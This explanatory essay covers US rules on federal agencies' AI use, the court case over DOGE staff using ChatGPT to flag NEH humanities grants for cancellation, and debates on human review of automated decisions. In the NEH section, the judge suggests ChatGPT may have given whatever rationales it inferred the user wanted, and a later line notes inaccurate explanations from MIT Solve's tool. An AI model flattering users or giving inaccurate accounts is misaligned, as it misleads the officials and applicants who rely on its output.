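The main US rules for federal agencies' use of AI are in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as access to credit, employment or important government services. Unlike the GDPR, the definition covers effects on organisations as well as people. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff and provide human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

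An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing. The memorandum doesn't apply to private foundations or lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but it doesn't require a person to make the decision.

An executive order of August 2025 requires political appointees to use independent judgement when they review discretionary grants, and not to routinely defer to other people's recommendations. Its aim was to strengthen political control over staff and peer reviewers, but an appointee who approves whatever an AI model recommends would hardly be using independent judgement either.

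In 2026 OMB was exploring AI that could flag grants out of line with the president's priorities. According to FedScoop, OMB director Russell Vought told a House subcommittee that agencies would use the tool with OMB and that it was "certainly not to take the place of agency officials". He said he didn't think the government had awarded a contract to develop it, and that such tools had not yet flagged any grants. Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez questioned whether a system that isn't accountable to Congress and may be impossible to audit should help make policy.

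Vought's assurance leaves open how much officials would rely on the flags. If they cancelled nearly every flagged grant, the tool would be a principal basis for the decisions even though officials signed the letters.

### How officials chose 1,400 humanities grants to cancel

A court has already examined a similar exercise. In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, sets out how officials selected them.

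NEH's founding statute requires several layers of human judgement for new awards. A council of private citizens with expertise in the humanities reviews applications, and the chair normally can't decide until the council has made a recommendation. The council can let the chair decide requests of $30,000 or less alone. It must still review those decisions, and the awards can't use more than 10% of the relevant annual funds.

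The cancellations bypassed this system. After President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), NEH staff rated existing grants by how closely they related to DEI and other disfavoured subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending, then took over the review. Neither had experience managing grants or judging humanities research.

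Fox used ChatGPT to look for reasons to cancel grants that NEH staff had marked "N/A". For each grant, he pasted in a short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh didn't read the applications.

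The projects ChatGPT classified as DEI included a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and the digitisation of old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have supplied whatever reasons it inferred the user wanted. A simpler explanation is that the prompt didn't define DEI, and without a definition almost any project about people or culture relates "at all" to diversity or inclusion. Testing the prompt on a few dozen grants first would probably have exposed the problem in an afternoon, but nobody seems to have done this.

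### Who checked the output

Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but McMahon found no evidence that he or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed them. The government couldn't point to a case in which Fox had disagreed with one of ChatGPT's DEI rationales and spared the grant. Many of the rationales were plainly absurd, so a careful reader would have rejected some of them.

NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, objected, writing to Fox that a project should keep its money if the stated rationale showed no DEI component. But he added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had produced the rationales. Fox had also told him of "pressure from the top" to act, and Cavanaugh later admitted that saying so was a tactic to speed things up.

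DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an address outside NEH. About 1,477 grants were on the lists to cancel, and only about 40 from the Biden years were kept. McDonald later testified that he had been the final decision-maker, but he couldn't explain why some grants had been kept and similar ones cancelled, and McMahon called his signature a "fig leaf".

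### What the court decided

In May 2026 McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment because officials had targeted grants for the viewpoints they associated with them. The cancellations also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and DOGE had no authority from Congress to cancel NEH grants.

None of these grounds depends on AI. If Fox had read every application himself and cancelled the same grants for the same reasons, he would still have lacked the authority to do so and would still have penalised people for their views.

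In its defence, the government suggested that any discrimination by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", so its classifications were the government's own. Under that reasoning, a public funder can't escape responsibility for a discriminatory decision by blaming its model.

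McMahon didn't bar officials from using a model to assess grants, or say how thoroughly they must check its output. She might have addressed that in ruling on the claim that the mass cancellation was arbitrary because nobody had considered the grants individually. She left that claim undecided because the plaintiffs had already won and recent Supreme Court orders had raised doubts about whether her court could hear it.

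The case also shows why records matter. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. McMahon then found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win their claim that DOGE lacked authority. She ordered a fuller search, and the government produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed that ChatGPT had been used. A funder that doesn't keep its prompts, the model's answers and the reviewers' changes may be unable to show that anyone exercised judgement.

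### The remedy and the appeals

The court permanently barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government had to withdraw its letters but didn't have to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. Under US law, claims for money owed under a federal contract generally go to a different court.

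The government appealed the ruling on 6 July 2026, the day before its deadline, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. It must comply in the meantime, but a higher court could still overturn the ruling. The plaintiffs have separately appealed over office closures and discontinued programmes, and a court was due to hear arguments in that appeal in May, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

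### The right to contest

A lawsuit is a slow way to correct a funding decision. Elizabeth Kadetsky, one of the NEH plaintiffs, was due to start a year of work on a book in May 2025, and alleged that NEH had required her to take leave from her university job. The final ruling came a week after that year ended, though an earlier order in the same lawsuit had suspended the cancellations while the case continued.

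A review inside the funding body can be much quicker. If a funder automatically refuses 600 individual applicants, 10% contest the decision, and each review takes an hour, the funder needs 60 hours of staff time. The reviewer must be free to change the result and should look at the application itself, because someone who only confirms that the software ran correctly isn't reconsidering the decision.

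Applicants can't contest a decision effectively without knowing the reasons for it. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated system used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in some high-risk decisions, even when a person made the final decision.

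The explanation also has to be accurate, unlike some that MIT Solve's tool wrote. Otherwise an applicant may use an appeal to disprove something that had no effect on the result.

An applicant's right to contest a decision can depend on whether a person actually made it. The "la Caixa" Foundation's 2025 rules bar appeals, which is easier to defend under Article 22 if the foundation's two reviewers make the decision themselves. If a court found that they only confirmed the models' output, the foundation might have to let applicants contest their removal.

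### The case against relying on a required human

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Requiring human oversight then makes a poor system look safe enough to use, and shifts blame from the officials who chose the system to the employee who failed to correct it.

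The evidence from funding partly supports him. In the "la Caixa" trial, the reviewers rescued no winning proposals and confirmed the removal of one. The trial would have given the foundation little support if it had justified its models by promising that people would catch the models' errors.

The main reply is that a human decision has value even if it isn't more accurate. A named official can be questioned, disciplined or overruled, and an applicant has someone to persuade. In the NEH case, the plaintiffs questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath, which they could not have done with ChatGPT, and the answers helped establish who had decided and on what grounds.

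But McDonald's signature also illustrates Green's concern, because it made the cancellations look like the lawful official's decision when he had no real control over them. A human decision provides accountability only if the person has the power to refuse the recommendation, knows where it came from and has time to examine it.

Green instead proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that any human oversight they propose will work, and to submit that justification for public review. This requirement is compatible with a right to human review. A funder could plant errors among its reviewers' cases, publish the share they catch, and, if that share is low, stop claiming that people make the system safe. Applicants would still need a person to hear their appeals.
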